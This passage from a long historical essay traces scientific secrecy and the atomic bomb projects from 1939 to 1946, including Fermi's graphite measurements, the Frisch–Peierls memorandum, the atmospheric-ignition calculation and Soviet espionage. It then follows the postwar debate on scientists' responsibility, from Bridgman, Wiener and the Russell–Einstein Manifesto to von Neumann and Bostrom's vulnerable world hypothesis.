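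| Source of the figure for pure carbon | Absorption |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg's prediction for the German army, 1939–40 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 (withheld) | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5 ± 1 |
| American repeat measurement, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern value for these experiments | 3.15 |

Germany therefore already had a prediction that matched the value Fermi measured. Bothe's result was too high mainly because he used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, as the Americans also did, and because he missed the boron in his graphite. Boron absorbs neutrons more than 200,000 times as readily as carbon, so a few parts per million can keep a reactor from working. Park and colleagues calculate that the best German graphite contained more boron than any that Fermi considered. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania.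 German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, before Fermi made his measurement. By the time the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron and thought purer carbon practically impossible to make.

This greatly weakens Weart's argument but doesn't quite refute it. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that his firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940, and a published result by Fermi might have led someone to ask about it. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published a favourable result on graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Secrecy also hurt America's friends, since British researchers dismissed graphite too until the Americans told them otherwise.

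The plutonium secret did not last long. German physicists worked out the idea themselves in July 1940, two months after Turner, and the British had it by early 1941. The Soviet Union learned of plutonium only in 1943, through spies, and its physicists found the neptunium letter only then, three years after it appeared. Withholding Turner's paper may therefore have delayed the Soviet Union more than it delayed Germany.

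Soviet physicists did learn something from the censorship itself. Ord writes that in 1940 they noticed the names of prominent physicists and chemists disappearing from American journals and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. In the best-known case, early in 1942, Georgy Flerov, a young physicist in the Soviet air force, went to a library in Voronezh. He had helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron, and he wanted to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and nothing on fission from the physicists who had published often on it in 1939. He reasoned that they were unlikely to have all lost interest at once, so the work must have become secret. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

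Flerov's conclusion was correct, but the evidence for it was weaker than it looked. Many American physicists had stopped publishing because they had moved to radar and other war work, and Smyth reports that this alone soon left Breit's committee with almost nothing to review. From Voronezh, Flerov could not have known whether physicists were withholding papers or had stopped writing them. Breit's committee had let some harmless fission papers through, and a steadier supply might have hidden the gap for longer. But somebody would have had to write them, and Ord doubts that there was any realistic way to avoid the problem.

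## The atomic bomb projects, 1940–1946

When Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, the British and American governments already believed that someone could build an atomic bomb during the war. Two years earlier, hardly any official in either country had thought so. Physicists knew by 1939 that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, but they had no good estimate of how much material a bomb would need.

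### From tens of tons to a pound

In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie in Paris, published an estimate of the critical mass. Ord gives Perrin's results as 44 tons for a bare sphere and 13 tons for one inside a shell that reflects escaping neutrons. Ord describes these as figures for uranium-235, but Perrin was calculating for ordinary uranium. No aeroplane could have carried such a bomb. That August Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to write. It described a bomb that would be carried by boat and blow up a port.

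In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany working in Birmingham, published a formula for the critical mass of a pure fissile material. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he put no numbers into it because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. Around February 1940 Otto Frisch, by then also in Birmingham, asked him what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. Using rough values and assuming that nothing would slow the neutrons down, they calculated a critical mass of about a pound, much smaller than the estimate for natural uranium.

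Frisch and Peierls explained the result to the British government in a secret paper, the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), much of it about the consequences of using a bomb. They predicted that the blast would probably destroy the centre of a big city and that radioactivity would go on killing people for days. They wrote that Britain could probably not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They still wanted Britain to build one, because they believed no shelter would protect people from a German bomb and the best reply they could think of was to threaten Germany with another. They therefore wanted production to start quickly, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb.

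Frisch and Peierls had no evidence of a German project. They thought it conceivable that Germany was building the weapon, because all the theory had been published, but also quite possible that nobody there had thought of it. They suggested ways to find out, such as watching German uranium purchases and the movements of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes.

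The new estimate made an atomic bomb something a government could plan for. The cost of a bomb depends on how much uranium-235 it needs and how much work it takes to separate each pound. Bohr had expected the separation to take the efforts of a whole country, but if a pound was enough, a single plant might separate that much in months. Britain set up a committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms and that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million.

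The Frisch–Peierls memorandum's figure for the critical mass of a bare sphere was too low by a factor of roughly a hundred, though *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the analysis fundamentally sound. Ord calculates that the American plants for uranium-235 cost more than 40 times what the MAUD committee had expected, and that the running cost of each bomb was about 70 times the committee's estimate. If British ministers had known the real cost in 1940, they might well have put off the idea until after the war.

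Meanwhile, the American project was stuck. Lyman Briggs, who ran the government's uranium committee, filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley what the British had found. For two years the Americans had considered only bombs that used slow neutrons, a design that would fizzle. Roosevelt approved a larger programme in October 1941, and heavy spending began in September 1942, when the army put Leslie Groves in charge.

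### The scale of the Manhattan Project

In 1942, scientists who understood the physics of a bomb still needed the material for one, either separated uranium-235 or plutonium made in a reactor. The designers also had to bring the material together fast enough for an explosion, which was fairly simple with uranium and very difficult with plutonium. The Americans were short of time but not of money, so they pursued both materials at once and tried several methods of separating uranium-235 in parallel.

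The American programme spent about $15 million in the three years before the government committed itself and about $1.8 billion in the three years after. The total was a huge sum for one weapon but equalled only about nine days of the country's war spending. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of national output. In June 1944 the Manhattan Project, the army's bomb programme, employed about 125,000 people. Conditions were bad and many workers left, so about half a million people worked on it at some point.

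| Part of the programme | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mostly uranium separation) | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 20% |
| Los Alamos laboratory and other research | 8% |
| Everything else, including aircraft | 12% |

About two-thirds of the money went on building plants rather than running them. Ord points out that the small share for research understates how much the science mattered, because money could not buy more first-rate physicists during a war. Still, the proportions show why publishing the physics did not enable everyone to build a bomb. Unlike Bacon's astrologers, who could practise in a back room, a bomb-maker in 1944 needed some of the largest factories in the world.

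### Five national programmes

All five of the major powers that Ord compares had some sort of nuclear programme during the war.

| Country | Effort | Position in mid-1945 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Small until 1942, then very large | Bombs of both kinds |
| Britain | Official programme from 1940, ahead on theory | No capacity to make the material; scientists at Los Alamos |
| Germany | Official programme from 1939, never expanded to an industrial scale | No self-sustaining reactor |
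| Soviet Union | Cut back after the invasion of 1941; about 20 scientists in 1943 | Short of uranium, no reactor |
| Japan | About 100 researchers from 1941 | Short of uranium, no reactor |

Ord calls this "something of a natural experiment". Several programmes lost years to an easily corrected mistake because nobody went back to check a plausible early assumption. In April 1942, three months before the Americans, German physicists ran a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, but they kept using an inferior fuel arrangement until February 1945. Soviet physicists assumed an even worse arrangement, concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, and learned otherwise from spies in 1943. The Americans' mistake about slow neutrons was similar, and British scientists corrected it.

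The five countries' bomb projects have serious flaws as an experiment. The countries differed in wealth, uranium and exposure to attack all at once, and they were not independent, since the British and Americans merged their work and the Soviets copied from both. With one success in five, nobody can say which American advantage was decisive. Money alone doesn't explain the German failure, because Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. Germany had also driven out many of its best scientists, including ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would win Nobel prizes and who left soon after Hitler took power. Ord doubts that the Americans would have finished during the war without British help. Groves called that help "helpful but not vital", but he also wrote that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

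### Could an explosion ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss a more powerful bomb, in which the heat of fission would start fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Edward Teller asked whether an ordinary atomic bomb might also start fusion in the nitrogen of the air. If each reaction released enough heat to start others nearby, fusion could spread around the world.

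Robert Oppenheimer, who was soon to run Los Alamos, took the train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did a calculation. In a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, Bethe said he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos to study more carefully.

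In 1946, a year after the first test, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote a secret report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain the calculation in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse can release up to 17.7 million electron volts, which heats the gas. But hot electrons also give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain to get a "safety factor". Fusion could spread through the air only if this factor fell below one.

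Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. In one version, they assumed that nuclei react whenever they touch. The safety factor still stayed above one at every temperature. It fell below three at around 100 billion degrees, but an atomic bomb heats the air to only a few million. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Physicists at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the early 1950s and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. One of them, Alexander Zucker, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly what the data were for.

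In a well-known story, Compton set a numerical limit on the risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which he said he would have preferred Nazi slavery to a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". In Horgan's account of the interview, Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the limit as three in one million, about nine times as high, and doubts how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's memoirs almost word for word. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

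The physicists accepted a physical argument that a few colleagues had checked and that left a wide margin of safety. They probably never agreed on an acceptable probability of igniting the atmosphere. Those who knew the argument better were more confident in it. At the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, the first atomic explosion, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, while Bethe worried only that the bomb might fail. The chemist James Conant, a senior administrator, saw the sky stay white for longer than he expected and thought for a moment that the air had ignited.

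Ord objects that wartime secrecy ruled out external review and that scientists who wanted the bomb had a motive to believe it was safe. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem separately while another group argued against going ahead. He also cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which Los Alamos scientists misjudged how one form of lithium would behave and got an explosion three times as large as they had predicted. He argues that people who could make that error after years of work could have made one in 1942. This is a fair warning about experts, but the Bravo team was trying to predict the actual size of an explosion. The ignition team assumed the worst at each step, so a moderate error would probably not have changed its answer. A separate check would still have taken few resources compared with what was at stake.

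### Attempts to govern the bomb's use

The scientists had little say in how their government would use the bomb. In 1941 Roosevelt restricted policy decisions to a small committee, and Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told the atomic scientists not to discuss or propose policy. Ord thinks excluding them was a big mistake, because the scientists thought about the long-term consequences much more than the politicians did.

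Niels Bohr was famous enough to get round the rule. He feared an arms race with the Soviet Union and wanted the Americans and British to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, as a first step towards shared control. In 1944 Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea outright, and that September the two leaders agreed to keep the bomb secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Since Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, telling Stalin would have revealed little. Churchill did not know that, and it isn't clear that openness would have changed Stalin's plans.

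Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter a German bomb. When a colleague told him late in 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme, he resigned. According to a memoir by the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, which Belfield (2022) draws on in *Are you really in a race?*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for this reason, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. Because he could not explain his resignation, it had little chance of starting a debate.

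Scientists at the Chicago laboratory had more time to think about policy because they had finished most of their work. In June 1945 seven of them, including Szilard, signed the report of a committee chaired by James Franck, a physicist who had left Germany in 1933. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its lead in nuclear weapons for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any later agreement to control them. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

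The committee that advised the president on the bomb had meanwhile asked its scientific panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, whether a harmless demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. They reluctantly concluded that it could not. Opponents of an attack were therefore arguing against several of the most respected physicists in the project. Teller suggested that using the bomb in war might help peace by showing people how terrible it was.

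Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman, dated 17 July 1945, the day after the Trinity test, and 69 colleagues signed it. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing the full terms, and to weigh the danger of starting an arms race. Truman never saw the petition. Ord and Belfield say that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, blocked it, but the more usual account is that Groves's office held it until shortly before the attack. The confusion may come from Szilard's visit to Byrnes in May, when, by Szilard's account, Byrnes told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

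The scientists had promised secrecy, so they couldn't appeal to the public or Congress, and every message had to pass through officials who could stop it. They also raised the matter late. By July 1945 the bombs were nearly ready, and the government was planning an invasion of Japan that it expected to cost many lives. Officials wanted above all to end the war, while the Franck Report and the petition were largely about what would happen after it.

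### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to that decision, because the Soviet Union also attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria on 9 August.

Estimates of how many people the bombs killed differ by a factor of about two (Wellerstein 2020, *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*). According to an article on the history website Bunk, writers mostly use one of two sets of figures. The low set, from studies in the 1940s, is about 70,000 deaths in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. The high set, from a 1977 re-estimate, is about 140,000 and 70,000. The total is therefore roughly 110,000 to 210,000. The two Hiroshima figures come from different studies that disagree about the underlying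 data, so later deaths from burns and radiation don't fully explain the gap. Ord, however, presents 70,000 as the immediate toll and 140,000 as the toll after five months.

### The Smyth Report and the spies

On 12 August 1945, three days after the attack on Nagasaki, the American government published Henry Smyth's official history of the project. Groves had commissioned it because thousands of scientists were about to go home, and he doubted that they would all keep quiet without a clear rule. They could now discuss whatever was in the Smyth Report, and the government could prosecute anyone who revealed more. The report covered uranium separation and plutonium production but left out key facts about bomb design.

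The first printing of the Smyth Report inadvertently included a secret sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The editors removed it from the next printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the deletion alerted them to the subject's importance, as the missing journal articles of 1940 had done before.

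The Smyth Report mostly confirmed what the Soviet Union already knew from its spies. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, around the time American scientists first learned of its contents. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came to Los Alamos with the British team, later supplied detailed documents on the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, independently passed on a description of the bomb. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, noted in 1944 that his latest batch of documents came to about 3,000 pages. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and its recruiters found that appealing to the good of the world worked better than offering money.

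Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The higher figure rests largely on plutonium, since without spies Soviet physicists might not have learned that it could be used in a bomb until the Smyth Report, more than two years later than they did. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably sped up the work, but that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The most valuable secret was that an atomic bomb worked, and no security system could have protected it for long, because the attack on Hiroshima revealed it to every government.

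### The race with Germany

Frisch later said that he kept pursuing the idea of a bomb in 1940 because Britain was at war and some German scientists had very probably thought of it too. Many who joined the Manhattan Project gave the same reason. Belfield, who wrote his essay as a warning to people working on AI, argues that they were mistaken. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against an all-out effort, because a bomb would take three or four years and the army needed the labour and materials sooner. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme. In his view, the American project therefore had no German bomb to deter, and it mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, since no government would have spent so much in peacetime. He adds that if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, international control might have had a better chance than it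 did in 1946, when the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed.

The decade is a guess, which Belfield presents as only plausible. He also claims, with weaker support, that Germany held back partly because Werner Heisenberg, its leading nuclear physicist, could not promise that a chain reaction would stop. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, did write that Heisenberg gave him no final answer on this and that Hitler disliked the thought that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. But Nautilus rejects this as the reason for the decision and instead cites doubts that a bomb could be ready in time.

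Ignorance of the German programme caused false alarms. After the first American reactor worked in December 1942, some physicists feared that Germany had been running one for years and might use its radioactive waste to poison Allied food. They began to study such a weapon, and stopped only when analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

Christian Ruhl of the charity Founders Pledge replied that Belfield's argument showed hindsight bias. He argued that nobody in 1942 could rule out a German bomb, and that a Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified the project. Ord agrees that it was reasonable to race, because Germany had started early and had the necessary industry. Belfield largely accepts this and calls the scientists "arguably right, ex ante", meaning given what they knew then. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms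 races'* (2022), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes much the same case against mistaken races but says the scientists were "surely right" to act in 1942.

The Allies were slow to learn the state of Germany's bomb project. Frisch and Peierls had listed things to look for in March 1940, but according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the United States set up a scientific intelligence programme only in the summer of 1942. It made little progress until the Manhattan Project took it over in September 1943. Ord finds the lack of spying puzzling, since the Allies went to great trouble to sabotage Germany's supply of heavy water. Better information would not always have slowed the bomb projects. News of the early German work might have sped up the American project, and Ord thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its own if it had learned in 1942 how far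 the Americans had got.

Belfield's argument is much stronger for the last year of the war. A reader of his essay pointed out that Rotblat had acted on information also available to his colleagues at Los Alamos, nearly all of whom stayed. Belfield agreed that it is probably harder to stop such a project than not to start it. Work on the bomb continued after Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, ten weeks before the Trinity test.

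## Scientists' responsibility for harmful uses: the debate since 1945

Scientists who wanted a say in how their government used the bomb had to argue in secret in 1945, but they could argue publicly after the war, when many of them felt responsible for what had happened. Robert Oppenheimer told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1947 that, in some crude sense, "the physicists have known sin", a line people often quote as a confession. But he also said in the lecture, printed as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), that scientists had achieved very little by taking responsibility for the fruits of their work and would achieve little in future. At worst, he said, it gave them an excuse to meddle in subjects they knew nothing about. He thought a scientist's true responsibility was to the integrity of science, though he called it "tragic naivete" to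 expect that this would make people use the results well.

### Bridgman's defence of free inquiry

Percy Bridgman, who had taught Oppenheimer at Harvard and won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1946, also rejected the guilt. Time magazine quoted him in 1948: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." In a 1947 essay, "Scientists and Social Responsibility", he argued that understanding nature takes everything a person has, so scientists can accept no limits on their tools or subjects, and that society should decide what happens to the results. In *Some of the broader implications of science*, he wrote that technology gives people more power over nature and over one another, and that "it is up to us" whether they use that power well.

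The philosopher Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, answers that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. A landowner who burns off brush in a dry summer is reckless if he knows the fire may spread, and negligent if he fails to consider that danger when he should have. Some jobs release people from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, but only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Nobody has the job of foreseeing harm on behalf of scientists. Douglas argues that anyone who took it on would need the power to overrule scientists at every stage of a project, which would destroy the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect.

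Her main example of scientists doing their duty is Hans Bethe's calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the air. It supports her less than she suggests, because Bethe was checking whether a test might go wrong, while the dispute with Bridgman is mostly about what other people do with a correct result. For such uses, her standard depends on what a reasonable scientist could foresee. Members of the group Science for Peace report often hearing that nobody can foresee the uses of research. Hahn and Strassmann could not foresee the uses of their work in 1938, but Joliot-Curie could by April 1939, after Szilard's warnings. He may have had good reasons to publish, but he had a duty to consider the risk.

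Bridgman himself did research for the war. Jalloh (2024) reports in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* that he measured how uranium and plutonium behave under great pressure, which helped the designers of the plutonium bomb, though he told reporters that he had been testing steel for armour. In March 1946 he wrote to Bethe about the nuclear tests planned at Bikini Atoll. He feared that the public might suppress science if it later learned that scientists had relied on a weak argument that the ocean would not explode. This worried him more than an actual explosion, which would not much affect "a world of dead men". Jalloh concludes that Bridgman let scientists take on responsibility by choice, as citizens, and objected only when others imposed it. This reading makes his position much more reasonable, but it means the public must depend on scientists volunteering to take responsibility.

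### Wiener's refusal

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wanted scientists to judge for themselves who should have their results. During World War II he had developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. A researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company later asked him for one of his wartime papers. Wiener refused, and The Atlantic Monthly published his letter as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nobody could assume that giving out scientific information was innocent. He thought missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would protect nobody at home. He admitted that his protest was only "pro forma", since the government owned the paper and could supply it, but he did not expect to publish anything in future that "irresponsible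 militarists" could use to do damage.

Wiener disliked military secrecy just as much. Wartime rules had kept scientists on the same project from talking to one another, and he thought such rules in peacetime would make scientists wholly irresponsible and eventually kill science. He would accept censorship only if he took part in it.

In *Pure Science*, an article for the Trotskyist paper Labor Action, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but asked where it would stop. Nobody can tell in advance which results will be useful to an army, so a scientist who withholds the dangerous ones may have to withhold everything. Wiener soon ran into this problem with *Cybernetics* (1948), his book on control and communication in animals and machines. In a passage reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he explained that a fast computer could act as the central nervous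 system of an automatic machine, which is as useful to a missile designer as to a factory owner. He conceded in the book that the field's founders could not suppress it, and that trying would only leave it to the least responsible engineers.

Wiener has a partial answer to Fenwick. He refused one request from a man who had told him its purpose, which a person can do without sorting all of science into safe and dangerous. A chemist can refuse to help a poisoner and still write a textbook. But the refusal does more to ease the chemist's conscience than to protect the victims, because the poisoner can buy the textbook. Dissent's *Arms and the Man* raises the further question of whether it is hopelessly idealistic to stay out of weapons research when the weapons might hold off a totalitarian enemy. Wiener's claim that missiles protect nobody doesn't settle this, because a country may build them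 to deter an attack, as Frisch and Peierls had proposed for the bomb in 1940.

### The duty to warn

Bertrand Russell wanted scientists to act together. On 9 July 1955, in London, he presented the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death that April. The eleven signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. They thought an agreement to give up nuclear weapons would help but not be enough, because both sides would start making bombs again once a war broke out. The signatories included Joliot-Curie, Bridgman and Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944. Bridgman's decision to sign fits Jalloh's reading of him.

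The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 called on scientists to meet. In July 1957, 22 people from both sides of the Cold War gathered in the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia, and the Pugwash conferences have continued since. Participants come as individuals, so they can discuss ideas that their governments are not ready to propose.

Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Scientists in public affairs* reports that critics accused outspoken scientists of "pulling rank" by implying that helping to make a discovery gave them special authority on its social effects. The signatories of the manifesto had tried to head this off by writing that they spoke as human beings, but people listened because most of them were famous scientists. The criticism is fair where they wrote about abolishing war, because they had no special knowledge of how to do it. But physicists did know what a hydrogen bomb would do to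 a city, and the public could not judge nuclear policy without that knowledge. In *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*, Jacob Bronowski blames the difficulty of such decisions on the distance between scientists and the public, which scientists are well placed to reduce.

Warnings can also be wrong, or too vague to check. In October 1947 Szilard wrote that if the current trend lasted another six months, the American and Soviet governments would more likely than not have lost control of events. The trend continued and an arms race followed, but the two countries never fought the war he feared, so it is still hard to say whether he was right.

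### Von Neumann's finite planet

John von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* appeared in Fortune in June 1955, a month before the manifesto. He had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found modern computing and recently joined the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. According to the magazine's note on von Neumann (1955), one of his computers played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb and improved scientists' understanding of the weather.

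Von Neumann starts with geography, arguing that people had used faster machines mainly to do bigger jobs over larger areas in the same time, rather than to finish the same jobs sooner, because human habits and reaction times set the pace. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, societies absorbed the strain by spreading into new territory and forming larger political units. By 1955 technology could affect the whole earth, so there was nowhere left to spread. He thought even the larger countries of western Europe had become too small by 1940 to survive a major military defeat.

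He expected energy, automation, communications and climate control to push further in the same direction. Industry's carbon dioxide, he wrote, might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. The essay covers both nuclear weapons and warming from fossil fuels, but it mentions carbon dioxide mainly as a sign that people could change the climate on purpose, for instance by spreading dark material on ice to melt it. He thought it unclear which regions would gain or lose from warming. He feared that countries would use climate control as a weapon, but did not treat the ordinary burning of fuel as a danger in itself.

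Like Bacon, von Neumann thought that the same techniques help and harm, and he added that the more useful a technique is, the more it can destabilize the world. He gave several reasons why nobody could solve the problem by banning the worst technologies:

- Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Officials who try to keep military science apart from open science succeed for perhaps five years.
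- A country that breaks a ban may gain a military advantage, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide. If countries could agree on an authority strong enough to do that, they would already have settled their conflicts.
- Industrial societies are too attached to invention to give it up, unless the disasters they fear have already happened.

In 1955 John von Neumann wrote that abolishing war would be a better solution than banning dangerous technologies, but that the revulsion against war after the First World War had lasted less than twenty years. The only safeguard he saw was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which would take patience, flexibility and intelligence. He took some comfort from the fact that humanity had come through similar tests before.

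His own argument weakens this comfort, since people came through the earlier tests partly because they had room to expand. Small decisions are also a poor safeguard if, as he says, a minor invention can decide a war before anyone has time to respond. His case against bans is weaker for weapons that need huge factories, as the first atomic bombs did. A ban can also be worth having even if it only causes delay, and he admits that keeping a military secret for a few more years can matter. Some of his forecasts were wrong. Energy did not become free within a few decades, as he thought it might, and nobody has learned to control the climate of whole regions.

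### Bostrom's urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have not yet drawn a black ball because they have been lucky. He also points out that they cannot uninvent a technology once they have it.

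In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Governments could not have removed all the metal and glass. People with a grudge, a ransom demand or mere curiosity would have destroyed many cities.

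Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everyone condemns, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

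| Bostrom's example | Who causes the damage | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nuclear weapons | A few destructive people among the many who are able | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| A safe first strike | Powerful states with strong reasons to attack | An authority that can restrain states |
| Much worse global warming | Huge numbers of people who each do slight harm | Rules that every state adopts |
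| An experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Researchers who intend no harm | More caution before the first attempt |

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that inventions don't come out of the urn at random, because engineers develop technologies step by step from earlier ones. He proposes that researchers map which technologies lead to which others, so that they can find the black balls before anyone draws them. Bostrom partly allows for this by suggesting that some balls have a texture that hints at their colour, and he wants researchers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. A map would help them do that, but an attacker could also use a good one to find dangerous technologies.

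### A thousand people or a million

Easy weapons are so dangerous because small chances add up. Suppose that each person able to cause a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, and that they all act independently. The chance that none of N people does it is 0.999999 multiplied by itself N times, so:

yearly risk = 1 − 0.999999ᴺ

| People able to cause a disaster | Yearly risk | Even odds of a disaster within |
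|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 690 years |
| 2,755 | 0.3% | about 250 years |
| 180,000 | 16% | just under 4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | about 8 months |

The two middle cases come from *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), which argues that engineered plagues are already frightening enough without AI. Its figure of 2,755 is the number of people and families who could spend a billion dollars on making one. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) used data from PubMed, a database of medical papers, in a similar model. Even with optimistic assumptions about behaviour, the median survival time for human civilization was decades to centuries. But nobody has measured the chance that a capable person would do such a thing, so these models show how risk grows with access but can't predict when a disaster would happen.

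Attacks may also cluster, because one inspires others or because most of the danger comes from a single cult. More years then pass without an attack, but the bad years are worse. Not knowing how likely people are to attack has a similar effect. If everyone has the same chance, equally likely to be zero or two in a million, the average is still one in a million, but the yearly risk of at least one attack among a million people falls from 63 per cent to 43.

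Defences also reduce the risk. If they stop 90 per cent of attempts, a million people pose only as much risk as 100,000 would without defences, and the yearly risk falls to about 10 per cent. To bring it back down to 0.1 per cent, defences would have to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts. Vaccines and similar measures can limit the damage from attempts that succeed. However, if everyone relies on the same defence, a single flaw in it could let every attempt through.

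Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause a disaster might lower this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether it would take hundreds of such people or just one to devastate civilization with a new weapon.

### The cost of watching everyone

Bostrom therefore imagines a surveillance system, a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software analyzes the recordings and sends anything suspicious to officers, who can question the wearer or send police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Because it would take years to build and a new weapon might spread within days, he argues that the system might have to be in place before anyone knew it was necessary.

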